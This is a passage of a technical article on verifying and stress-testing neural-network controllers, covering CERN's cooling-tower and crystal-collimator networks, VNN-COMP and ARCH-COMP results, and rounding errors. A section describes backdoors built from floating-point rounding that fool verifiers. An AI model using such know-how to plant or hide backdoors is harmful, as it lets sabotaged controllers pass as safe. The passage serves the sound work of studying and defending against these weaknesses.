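The order of the splits can greatly affect the running time. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for verifiers that look ahead before choosing a split, and shows that one of the best existing selection rules is a special case of this recipe. Shrinking each part before splitting it further can also save time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) does this by using linear constraints to cut away regions that cannot contain a violation.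 In its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports that this can reduce the running time by more than half in proofs about the stability of neural-network controllers.

### Why complete verification is hard

In the worst case, the number of cases explodes with all of these methods. The 32 hidden units of the cooling-tower network have 2³² (about 4.3 billion) on/off combinations, although most of these cannot occur with only three inputs.

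Computer scientists have a more general reason to expect trouble. In the classic problem 3-SAT, one has to find true-or-false values for a list of variables so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition such as "p or q or not r". A ReLU can check this clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

ReLU(r − p − q)

is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses. Then y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Network inputs can also take values such as 0.5, but a second output can rule them out. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1. If y₂ is the sum of these expressions, the condition y₂ ≤ 0 leaves only true-or-false inputs.

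A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does that in every case. But a proposed violating input is easy to check by running the network. These two properties make the verification problem NP-complete.

The construction is useful for testing verifiers because whoever writes the formula can know the right answer in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 such networks, half with a solution and half without, which the yearly competition uses to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

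### Four methods on the same network

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared three tools against exhaustive testing. PLCverif, CERN's own open-source tool, converts the PLC program into a model of all the paths the program can take, then passes the model to a model checker, which searches all possible executions for one that breaks a property. Z3 is a general SMT solver from Microsoft Research. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, is a specialised verifier for ReLU networks that pushes sets of values through the layers. The researchers also tried two other specialised verifiers, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, but abandoned them because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

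| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability (mean) | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s | Yes |
| Fan-speed reachability (mean) | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s | Yes |
| Fan-speed rule | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | unclear | Yes |
| Monotonicity | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s | Yes |
| Softmax overflow | 11 s | not possible | not possible | No |
| Robustness | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | not possible | Yes |

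nnenum took less than a second wherever it clearly applied. PLCverif was the slowest on most of the properties, but only PLCverif could express all six. It can compare one PLC cycle with the next, which is how the researchers wrote the robustness check, and it includes the softmax because it works on the complete program.

For exhaustive testing, the team ran the network on every allowed input in steps of 0.1 °C. Fernández Adiego's slides give the ranges as 20 to 25, 23 to 27 and 8 to 21 °C, which makes 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. The tests took 288 seconds and checked all the properties together. PLCverif used the same steps but needed longer than that for four of the six properties.

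This advantage disappears quickly as the problem grows. At the same speed, adding a fourth input with 100 possible values would make the run take eight hours, and adding a fifth would make it take more than a month. With three inputs in steps of a hundredth of a degree, the run would take about three days. Testing also gives no information about temperatures between the steps, whereas nnenum treats temperature as continuous. Engineers could avoid this problem by having the PLC round every reading to a tenth of a degree before the network receives it. The tests would then cover every input the network could receive, as long as the program also rejected readings outside the tested ranges.

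The network broke the fan-speed rule for at least one combination of temperatures, selecting ventilation with a fan speed outside the range of 60 to 100 per cent. When the researchers entered the three temperatures in Siemens' PLC simulator, the original PLC program produced the same error. The paper's text and its results table differ on whether nnenum found this case or could not check the rule.

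A rule-based limit like those at Yokkaichi could force the speed back into the permitted range, but it would not explain why the network output the wrong speed, perhaps because ventilation was the wrong mode. The other remedy is to retrain the network with the counterexamples and verify it again, though Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note there is no settled method for repairing a network.

### The verified model and the deployed program

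nnenum was fast partly because it had an easier problem to solve. To use it, the researchers had to change the network in three ways.

They removed the softmax because nnenum could not handle it. This does little harm when choosing a mode, because the exponential function always increases, so the highest score gets the largest softmax output. Rounding can still turn two nearly equal scores into a tie. However, removing the softmax also removes the question of overflow from the analysis.

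They also split the network into one part for the mode and one for the fan speed, because nnenum accepted only one kind of output at a time. This is more serious because the fan-speed rule links the two outputs. For example, the speed part can harmlessly give 40 per cent at some temperatures if the mode part never selects ventilation there. Checking the rule therefore requires both parts.

The team copied the weights by hand from the PLC code into another file format, and the verifier used different number types from the PLC. If they made a copying error, the proof would apply to a different network from the one in the PLC code.

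Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, switching to a specialised verifier when PLCverif becomes too slow, and checking the results in a simulator. The simulator can confirm or refute each counterexample in a single run, but it cannot reproduce a proof that no violation exists, because such a proof covers infinitely many inputs. If a translation error causes the verifier to miss a violation, it reports that none exists, and the engineers have no counterexample to simulate. With a network this small, they could at least run both versions on all 273,921 inputs and compare the outputs.

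PLCverif avoids the translation into another network format. But Fink and colleagues, looking back at this study two years later, conclude that model checking, the method it uses, is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs. They attribute this to the huge number of possible states and the computation needed to reason about floating-point arithmetic.

Some of the obstacles from 2023 are now smaller. Specialised verifiers read properties in a standard format called VNN-LIB, and version 2.0, released in 2026, allows a query to involve several networks or several copies of one. Engineers could use it to give both halves of the cooling-tower network the same temperatures and state the fan-speed rule across them. They could also check monotonicity between any two inputs, which requires two copies of the network. The 2023 check covered only inputs hotter than one fixed starting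 point. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the competition's problems in the new format.

Even with a perfect translation, the proof would not cover the towers' behavior, because the six properties concern the network's output over at most two consecutive cycles, not the water temperature over many cycles. For other controllers, a proof would also leave out the processing of sensor signals before they reach the network, because verifiers cannot handle it.

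### Proofs and rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but a PLC or a graphics processor rounds after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means that a verifier's proofs hold for the ideal network, from practical soundness, which means that they hold for the numbers the deployed network produces.

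Their examples use simple sums. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same sum gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

The researchers used such sums as switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They inserted units whose output depends on the number format or the order of addition, and each switch controlled a backdoor that changed the network's answers. The network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. One version worked normally on a graphics processor when it received ten images at a time, but failed on the same processor when it received them one by one.

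They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on the number format and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. None of the environments in the study triggered that hardest backdoor, but the researchers argue that a sound verifier should still allow for it. The easiest of the three fooled no verifier. The problem had been known since at least 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented ways to find inputs for which two verifiers were wrong.

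Rounding is a much smaller worry in a network that nobody has tampered with. When a computer adds n numbers t₁, …, tₙ in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

(n − 1)·2⁻²⁴·(|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)

Each neuron in the cooling-tower network adds at most eight weighted inputs and one constant. If the absolute values of these terms total 100, the rounding error is below 0.00005. Later layers can enlarge the error, but engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a fan speed of at least 60.1 per cent instead of 60. Such a margin does not rule out the backdoors, because they contain very large numbers that cancel each other out. With terms as large as 2²⁴, the same formula gives an error bound of several whole units.

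The danger is therefore greatest when the plant's operators cannot fully trust the network's supplier, or when an intruder has replaced the network during an update. A proof about the ideal network can then make a sabotaged controller look safe.

PLCs have an advantage here because the loop in CERN's program adds its terms one after another, while graphics processors run many additions in parallel and may change their order between runs. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers can achieve practical soundness in such a predictable environment if they follow the exact order, precision and rounding of the deployed program. PLCverif comes close, because it checks the PLC's own code with the PLC's number types. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers and lets engineers put a firm limit on the rounding error.

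### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, compared with seven tools in the final ranking the year before. The main track contained 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit.

α,β-CROWN won again, as it has every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The total gives a flattering picture, because almost a third of the problems come from one collection of small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. nnenum, which CERN chose in 2023, solved 1,378 problems and finished eleventh. However, it entered only 13 of the 24 sets of problems. Its developer Stanley Bak also took part in the team behind the runner-up, Vibecheck,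 which solved 3,108. That team created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties let only one pixel change, so most of its units stay either active or inactive throughout. Much smaller networks can be harder. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, including 14 per cent of those for one network.

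Industrial controllers often have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, so a better comparison is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units, about nine times as many hidden units as the cooling-tower network. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, the problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem. A network like CERN's is well within the range of current tools, and the harder work is stating the right properties and making sure that the verified network matches the one on the PLC.

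Verifiers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so developers have a strong reason to make their tools return "unknown" when a result is uncertain.

Rounding even complicates how competitions score the tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers might have to count both as correct. From 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival that claims a proof.

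A counterexample is easy to check, but when the tool returns "proved", a plant engineer mostly has to trust it. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

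## Measuring robustness by attack: CERN's crystal collimators

The cooling-tower network has three inputs, few enough for engineers to test every combination of temperatures in small steps. Another network at CERN takes up to 1,260 readings at a time and helps operators turn crystals in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to the right angle. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured its robustness by attacking it. Almost 80 per cent of the test inputs kept their original label under an attack limited to changes that a real signal could contain, but less than 10 per cent did under an attack without that limit.

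### Finding the angle

Particles that stray from the beam form a halo around it. If they aren't removed, they can damage the accelerator with radiation, add background noise to the experiments or heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. Since 2023, the LHC has used bent silicon crystals to steer the halo of its heavy-ion beams into an absorber. A particle that enters the crystal nearly parallel to its planes of atoms travels between them and follows the bend, an effect called channelling.

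The correct crystal angle is hard to find. In *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation of the Crystal*, D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues put the limit for efficient channelling at about 2.5 microradians near the LHC's full energy, while the device that turns the crystal has a range of 20,000 microradians. Operators rotate the crystal slowly and watch two beam-loss monitors. When channelling starts, losses near the crystal fall because fewer particles collide with its atoms, and losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak.

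The network assigns each window of the two signals to one of three classes: channelling, no channelling, or "partial well", a shallower dip caused by other planes in the crystal. It is convolutional, applying the same small learned filters at every position along the signal. Collimation experts labelled the 1,689 examples used to develop it. During a scan, the window moves forward one reading at a time, so operators see a curve of the channelling probability. They choose the region where the curve is high, and a numerical method finds the exact angle.

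The network is only advisory, but CERN has used this kind of classifier on the real machine. According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, engineers built an earlier version into the software that controls the crystal's rotation, and that version detected channelling in a test with lead ions.

If the network wrongly detects channelling at a poor angle, operators may stop the scan too early and leave the crystal where it cleans the beam badly. If it misses channelling at the best angle, they have to repeat the scan, which uses scarce beam time. D'Andrea and colleagues considered a false detection more harmful than a missed one, so they judged CERN's first version of the classifier by its precision, the share of its detections that were correct.

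Operators have some protection against a false detection because they align the crystals with low-intensity beams. *Crystal Channelling Optimisation in the LHC Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Vella, Mirarchi and colleagues, notes that operators also validate the chosen angle with loss maps, which show where around the ring the beam loses particles.

### Why formal tools did not fit

Before a window reaches the network, the software normalises each channel:

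N(x) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the mean of the channel's readings in that window and σ(x) is their standard deviation. This normalization removes differences in the level and scale of the losses but keeps the shape of the signal. The software then puts zeros in front of any window shorter than 630 readings, because the network needs an input of fixed length.

Verifiers handle multiplication by fixed weights, addition and ReLUs well. But normalisation makes each value depend on every reading in its channel, through squares, a square root and a division. Fink and colleagues explain that each verifier needs its own sound method of bounding these operations, and most lack one.

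A window of four readings, 1, 1, 3 and 3, illustrates the difficulty. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If no reading changes by more than r, the distance between a reading and the mean changes by at most 2r, and the standard deviation by at most r. With errors of up to 0.1 in each reading, the last normalised value must therefore lie between 0.8/1.1 and 1.2/0.9, or about 0.73 and 1.33. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) derives bounds for a similar calculation in a different kind of network.

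Its true range is only about 0.89 to 1.10. The bound is almost three times too wide because, like interval arithmetic, it doesn't account for the link between the numerator and denominator. Better bounds may come, since *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs, and Fink and colleagues plan to work on bounds for nonlinear preprocessing.

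The network's size would probably have caused trouble too. Its two convolutional layers contain 630 × (256 + 160), or about 262,000, ReLUs, compared with 32 hidden units in the cooling-tower network.

### Noise that could really occur

The researchers had to decide which disturbances to allow. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. The change δ at time t in channel c therefore has two parts:

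δ(t, c) = σ(c)·[ε₁·u(t) + ε₂·v(t, c)]

The attack sets u(t), which is the same for both channels, and v(t, c), which is separate for each. Both u and v stay between −1 and 1. σ(c) is the standard deviation of channel c in the original window. At the main noise level, ε₁ is 0.10 and ε₂ is 0.02, so no reading can move by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers took both ε values from recordings of normal signals and regard them as a cautious upper limit.

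A fluctuation in the beam pushes both signals the same way. The split between shared and separate noise greatly restricts the attack, because the changes in the two channels can never differ by more than 0.04 standard deviations at any moment. If the attack could move each channel freely by 0.12, the changes could differ by 0.24. It could then hide channelling very effectively by filling in the dip at the crystal while cutting down the peak at the absorber.

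Limiting the noise to 0.12 of each window's own standard deviation is least convincing for windows without channelling, which are the ones where a false detection can happen. Much of the variation in these windows may itself be noise, so a second recording under the same conditions could differ by far more than the limit.

*MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, searches for an input change that moves the network's score towards a chosen target and is as probable as possible given the known measurement uncertainties. It sets no hard limit on the size of the change.

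### Attacking the whole pipeline

The widely used software libraries Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offer ready-made attacks. Fink and colleagues mainly used projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the network's error depends on each input, moves every input a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the permitted limit, and repeats.

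The easiest way to run PGD here is to attack the normalised window just before it enters the network. Fink and colleagues prove that this can produce inputs that no signal could yield. Every normalised channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the monitors recorded, and changing a single value moves the mean away from 0. In the four-reading example, raising the last value from 1 to 1.2 gives a mean of 0.05, so no set of readings normalises to −1, −1, 1 and 1.2.

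The attack could also add 0.1 to all the normalised values. A real disturbance that raises all the readings equally has no effect on the network, because normalisation subtracts it. A naive attack may also change the zeros in front of a short window, where there are no readings to disturb. Correcting the inputs afterwards is unreliable, since normalising again or restoring the zeros can undo the change that altered the label.

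The researchers therefore made the preprocessing part of the model under attack. Their wrapper is an extra layer that takes the noise variables u and v as its input:

1. It scales u and v by the formula above and adds the result to the recorded window.
2. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the disturbed window and normalises it.
3. It sets the padded positions to zero.
4. It passes the result to the original network.

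PGD can follow the slope of the error back through all four steps. Attack libraries can handle the wrapped network as an ordinary model with 1,890 inputs, each between −1 and 1, so they need no modification. Any choice of inputs within those limits corresponds to noise that the formula allows.

### What the attacks found

Without noise, the network classified 278 of the 296 test windows correctly, an accuracy of 0.939. In Foolbox, the realistic attack at the main noise level changed 61 labels, leaving a robust accuracy of 0.794. The naive attack, which applied one limit to all values and ignored padding and normalisation, left a robust accuracy of 0.095. An engineer who trusted that number would conclude that slight noise could change the answer for 268 of the 296 windows, and would probably reject the network. When the researchers turned the naive attack's inputs back into signals and ran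 them through the real pipeline, robust accuracy rose to 0.767.

An unrealistic attack can also make a network look more robust than it is. In ART, the realistic attack changed 48 labels. When the researchers also let it alter the padding, ART reported 84 changes, but only 24 passed the check against the real pipeline. This second attack had used up its search on impossible changes and missed at least 24 windows with real weaknesses.

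A version of the naive attack that respected the padding and renormalised its inputs gave 0.669 both before and after the check, but it is unclear whether the check enforced the whole noise model. If it did, realistic noise can change at least 98 labels and 0.794 is much too high. However, the description of the check mentions only the padding and the limits for each channel. A disturbance can satisfy those and still push the two signals in opposite directions. If the check allowed such disturbances, 0.669 applies to a harsher noise model.

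Robust accuracy in this study is the share of windows whose label the attack leaves unchanged, even if that label was wrong to begin with. The network mislabelled 18 windows before the attack, so the share of all windows that were labelled correctly both before and after it is between 0.733 and 0.794. The measure also treats all label changes equally, and the published figures do not show how many of the 61 changes were false detections of channelling.

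Like all results from attacks, these figures are upper estimates of robustness. With the same attack settings and noise limits, ART changed 13 fewer labels than Foolbox, so at least 13 windows that looked robust in ART were not. A better attack might lower the Foolbox figure too. The small test set adds a statistical uncertainty of about five percentage points either way, even if the windows are independent.

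### Training against the attack

Fink and colleagues then tried to repair the network by adversarial fine-tuning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error L on the recorded examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst disturbance of each example:

minimise over θ the sum of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum is over all permitted δ

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly, so the researchers approximated it with PGD. They took the trained network and trained it further on freshly attacked examples with their correct labels y. In their experience, this worked better than adversarial training from scratch.

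| Network | No noise | ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.01 | ε₁ = 0.10, ε₂ = 0.02 | ε₁ = 0.20, ε₂ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

At the highest noise level, robust accuracy rose by 18.6 percentage points, but the attack still changed 125 labels. At the main level, the number of changed labels fell from 61 to 41. Accuracy without noise rose slightly, by a single window, although adversarial training often lowers it. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains difficult.

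### Errors that last

An operator who watches a whole scan will probably ignore one odd classification among many normal ones. A run of wrong answers that changes smoothly from window to window is harder to spot, but also harder to produce. Neighbouring windows share all but one reading per channel, so an attacker has to use one consistent disturbance across the scan rather than new noise for each window.

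To test whether this was possible, the researchers took one recorded scan that contained all three classes and searched for a single disturbance that would lower the channelling probability in windows 190 to 205. The disturbance they found changed the classification from channelling to partial well across those windows and left the rest of the curve looking the same, so the operator would have seen a believable scan with no good angle in it.

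This demonstration used only one trace, so it does not show how often such disturbances exist. It also concerns missed channelling, which is less harmful than a false detection. Fink and colleagues did not test whether noise could cause a false detection that lasts as long.

Engineers can also ask whether a given run of errors could continue for another window. Only the newest reading in each channel can still change, because the earlier noise is already fixed. Proving that the run must end still requires verification, but with only two numbers free to vary, engineers could at least test very closely spaced values, as at the cooling towers. RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026* announces a follow-up by Fink, Fernández Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen on verifying such properties over sliding windows, stated in a logic for signals that change over time.

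Lasting errors will matter more if software takes over from the operators. The device that turns the crystals heats up during operation, which makes them drift out of alignment. A conventional optimiser already corrects this drift automatically, using the beam-loss monitors. Vella and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning controllers for this task. One found the right angle in about 92 per cent of simulated runs but failed to settle when used on the real machine. Another succeeded in about 95 per cent of simulated runs and worked on the real machine, but slowly. CERN switched off the LHC in June 2026 and expects to start operating the upgraded machine in 2030.

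### Prove, attack, repair

*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a general three-stage procedure for networks that are too hard to verify. Engineers first try to prove that the network is robust. If it is too complex or has too many inputs, they attack it instead. If an attack succeeds, they try to make the network more robust, for example by adversarial training or by adding noisy copies of the training data. The French researchers were from the institute IRT SystemX and CEA, the French atomic energy commission, and worked within Confiance.ai, a state-funded programme on trustworthy AI.

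The order is not fixed. Ibn Khedher and colleagues also advise engineers to begin with attacks when a proof would take a lot of computation, since a network already known to fail is hardly worth verifying. They left industrial trials to future work and considered the methods for time series not yet advanced enough. The collimator study fills part of that gap, although its authors do not present it as an application of the French procedure.

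The repair stage can raise measured robust accuracy without making the network safer. Gradient masking, one of the defences that Ibn Khedher and colleagues list, does this by hiding the slopes that attacks like PGD follow. Such an attack may then fail, as the search on the toy valve controller did when it started at 79.5 °C. Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. Engineers can check for masking with black-box attacks, which estimate the slopes from the model's outputs or use only its decisions. The published collimator figures come from PGD, so a black-box attack on the fine-tuned network would be a useful addition.

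*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, a later Confiance.ai paper by Awadid and Robert, turned the testing stage into a procedure for engineers. Engineers first state how much the model's performance may drop at a given strength of disturbance, then disturb the test data and compare the results. If the collimator team accepted changed labels in up to 15 per cent of windows, the original network would pass at the lowest noise level, where 12.8 per cent of labels changed, but fail at the main level, where 20.6 per cent changed. The fine-tuned network would pass at the main level, with 13.8 per cent.

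If a model narrowly fails, the procedure allows engineers to reduce the disturbance until it passes. This is a good way to find how much noise the model can tolerate, but it does not show that the model meets the original requirement, because the noise in the plant stays the same. Awadid and Robert report that the programme evaluated the framework on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems the framework found.

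### Guarantees from random samples

Engineers can also get a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof but says more than a failed attack. They draw random disturbances from a stated distribution and run each one through the whole pipeline. If the label stays the same in all of n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the probability p of a change satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05

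With 3,000 trials, p is at most about 0.1 per cent. The method needs no bounds on the normalisation, since the engineers only run the software. But the result holds for only one window. At 0.1 per cent per window, scans of 500 windows could still produce an average of one wrong label every two scans.

The guarantee covers random noise, which is far milder than an attack. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 900 readings and noise can move each reading up or down by 0.1. Random movements mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 3. An attacker who moves every reading in the same direction changes it by 90. Random sampling therefore suits electronic noise, provided the engineers know its distribution. It suits beam fluctuations that push many readings the same way less well, unless the distribution includes them. It gives no protection against sabotage.

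Randomised smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee against the worst case. Instead of classifying a window once, the software adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original window barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot easily overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning class has probability p, above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every change δ with

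‖δ‖₂ < s·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. The software must estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, and each answer requires thousands of runs.

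The limit is too small for the collimator signals. A disturbance of 0.12 standard deviations in all 1,260 readings has a total size of 0.12 × √1260, or about 4.3. To cover it with p = 0.99, the software would have to add noise with almost twice the standard deviation of the signal, which would hide most of the pattern the network needs. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the noise would still have to exceed the signal's standard deviation. Smoothing is better suited to disturbances that affect only a few readings, such as a brief spike in one monitor.

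## Proving that a control loop stays safe over time: benchmark plants

A wrong label from CERN's classifier affects the crystals only if an operator acts on it. When a network moves a valve itself, each output affects the next input, so a proof about a single pass, like those for the cooling towers, covers only one step of the loop. To prove that the loop stays safe, either for a limited time or indefinitely, engineers therefore have to analyse the network together with the plant's equations.

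### A tank and two ReLUs

Let x be the level of a tank in metres above its set point, and let a small network choose the net inflow u once a minute. The level responds by

x(next) = x + 0.5u

The network has two ReLU units and computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. The next level is therefore 0.5x, so the deviation halves every minute.

This network is very robust, since an error of 0.1 in the reading changes the output by 0.1. But if engineers connect it to a narrower tank, where the same inflow raises the level five times as far, the next level is x − 2.5x, or −1.5x. A level that starts 1 metre too high becomes 1.5 metres too low, then 2.25 metres too high, and the tank soon overflows. The network is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from its robustness which loop is safe.

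If the level in the original tank starts anywhere between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the same range for u, then adds the ranges to get a next level between −1.5 and 1.5. A second step gives −2.25 to 2.25. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58 metres, while the true range is about ±1 millimetre. The error comes from including combinations such as x = 1 with u = 1, which the network never produces.

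The remedy is to keep u as a function of x until the end of the calculation. Linear relaxation does this, as in the earlier toy networks. With the upper line (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x) and a lower line αx for ReLU(x), where α is between 0 and 1, the verifier obtains

x(next) ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)·x + 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, which at least shows that the range does not grow. With α = 1 it is 0.5, the exact answer. The lower bound works the same way.

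*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, applies the same idea to much larger loops. The engineer writes the network and the plant's equations as one formula, and the verifier bounds the whole formula, including any products, sines and divisions in the plant model.

### Following the plant step by step

Repeating this calculation gives an estimate of the reachable set after each control action. If differential equations describe the plant, the verifier first bounds the network's output for every state in the current set, then computes where the plant can go before the next control action. It must also cover the moments between control actions, because a level can cross a limit and return before the controller reads it again. The plant is safe for the period if none of these sets touches the unsafe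 region. If one does, the plant may still be safe, because the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones.

With several state variables, the shape of the sets affects how much error builds up. Suppose a plant's state rotates 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the starting set is an upright square centered on the origin. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the verifier redraws the box at every step, it is 16 times as wide after eight steps, even though the true set is back where it started. Verifiers limit this growth by using more flexible shapes or by computing several steps at once. Computing two steps at once adds no error in this example, because a 90-degree rotation puts the square exactly on itself.

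ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that a controller that acts more often usually performs better but is harder to prove safe. The proof needs more steps to cover the same time, and each step adds error to the calculated set of states the system could reach. If every step enlarged that set by 1 per cent, 100 steps would make it 2.7 times as large and 1,000 steps about 21,000 times. They avoided these steps by replacing the network with local linear formulas, each with a margin wide enough to contain the network's true output. This let them analyse a controller that acts continuously.

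Another way to shorten the chain is to work from both ends. Suppose the tank's level has to come within 0.1 metres of the set point. A backward calculation shows that it will do so in one step from anywhere within 0.2 metres, and in three steps from anywhere within 0.8. A forward calculation from the full starting range shows that the level is within 0.5 metres after one step. Since 0.5 is less than 0.8, every start reaches the goal in four steps.

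Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, automated this for plants with nonlinear equations. Any error in the backward set for a goal must make the set too small, because it may contain only states that are certain to reach the goal. For an unsafe region, the set must contain every state that might lead there, so any error must make it too large.

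How much time FABRIC saves depends on how hard the plant is to verify. For a simple car model with the largest of three networks, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe states. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, so the comparison is with FABRIC's total of 794 seconds, which makes FABRIC 3.7 times as fast. It was about 2.2 times as fast with the two smaller networks. For a rotating rigid body, the two FABRIC proofs together took about twice as long as forward analysis, and for the easiest plant about eight times as long. All these results are for discrete-time models, so they don't cover what the plant does between steps.

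### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues took their three plants from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth edition of the competition's category for neural-network controllers. The organisers run the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them. Three of the four tools appear in the table. CORA comes from the Technical University of Munich, CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, and JuliaReach is an open-source project by researchers in Denmark, Mexico and Uruguay.

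| Plant and requirement | Time (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car: keep a safe distance | 5 s (50) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Cart with rotating weight: stay within limits | 20 s (20) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Same cart, two other controllers: reach a target | 5 s (10) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Simple car model: reach a target | 10 s (50) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
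| Aircraft collision advice: keep vertical separation | 10 s (10) | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum: reach a safe angle and stay there | 1 s (20) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Double pendulum, first controller: stay within limits | 1 s (20) | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| Double pendulum, second controller: tighter limits | 0.4 s (20) | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
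| Airplane: stay within limits | 2 s (20) | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Rotating rigid body: avoid a region | 3 s (30) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Quadrotor: reach an altitude and hold it | 5 s (50) | Proved | Proved | Smaller starting set only |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 40 s (40) | Unknown | No result | Smaller starting set only |
| Robot, ordinary training: pass an obstacle, reach a goal | 6 s (30) | Proved | Proved | Not proved |
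| Robot, robust training: same task | 6 s (30) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Cart balancing a pole: settle upright | 10 s (500) | Smaller starting set only | Unknown | No result |

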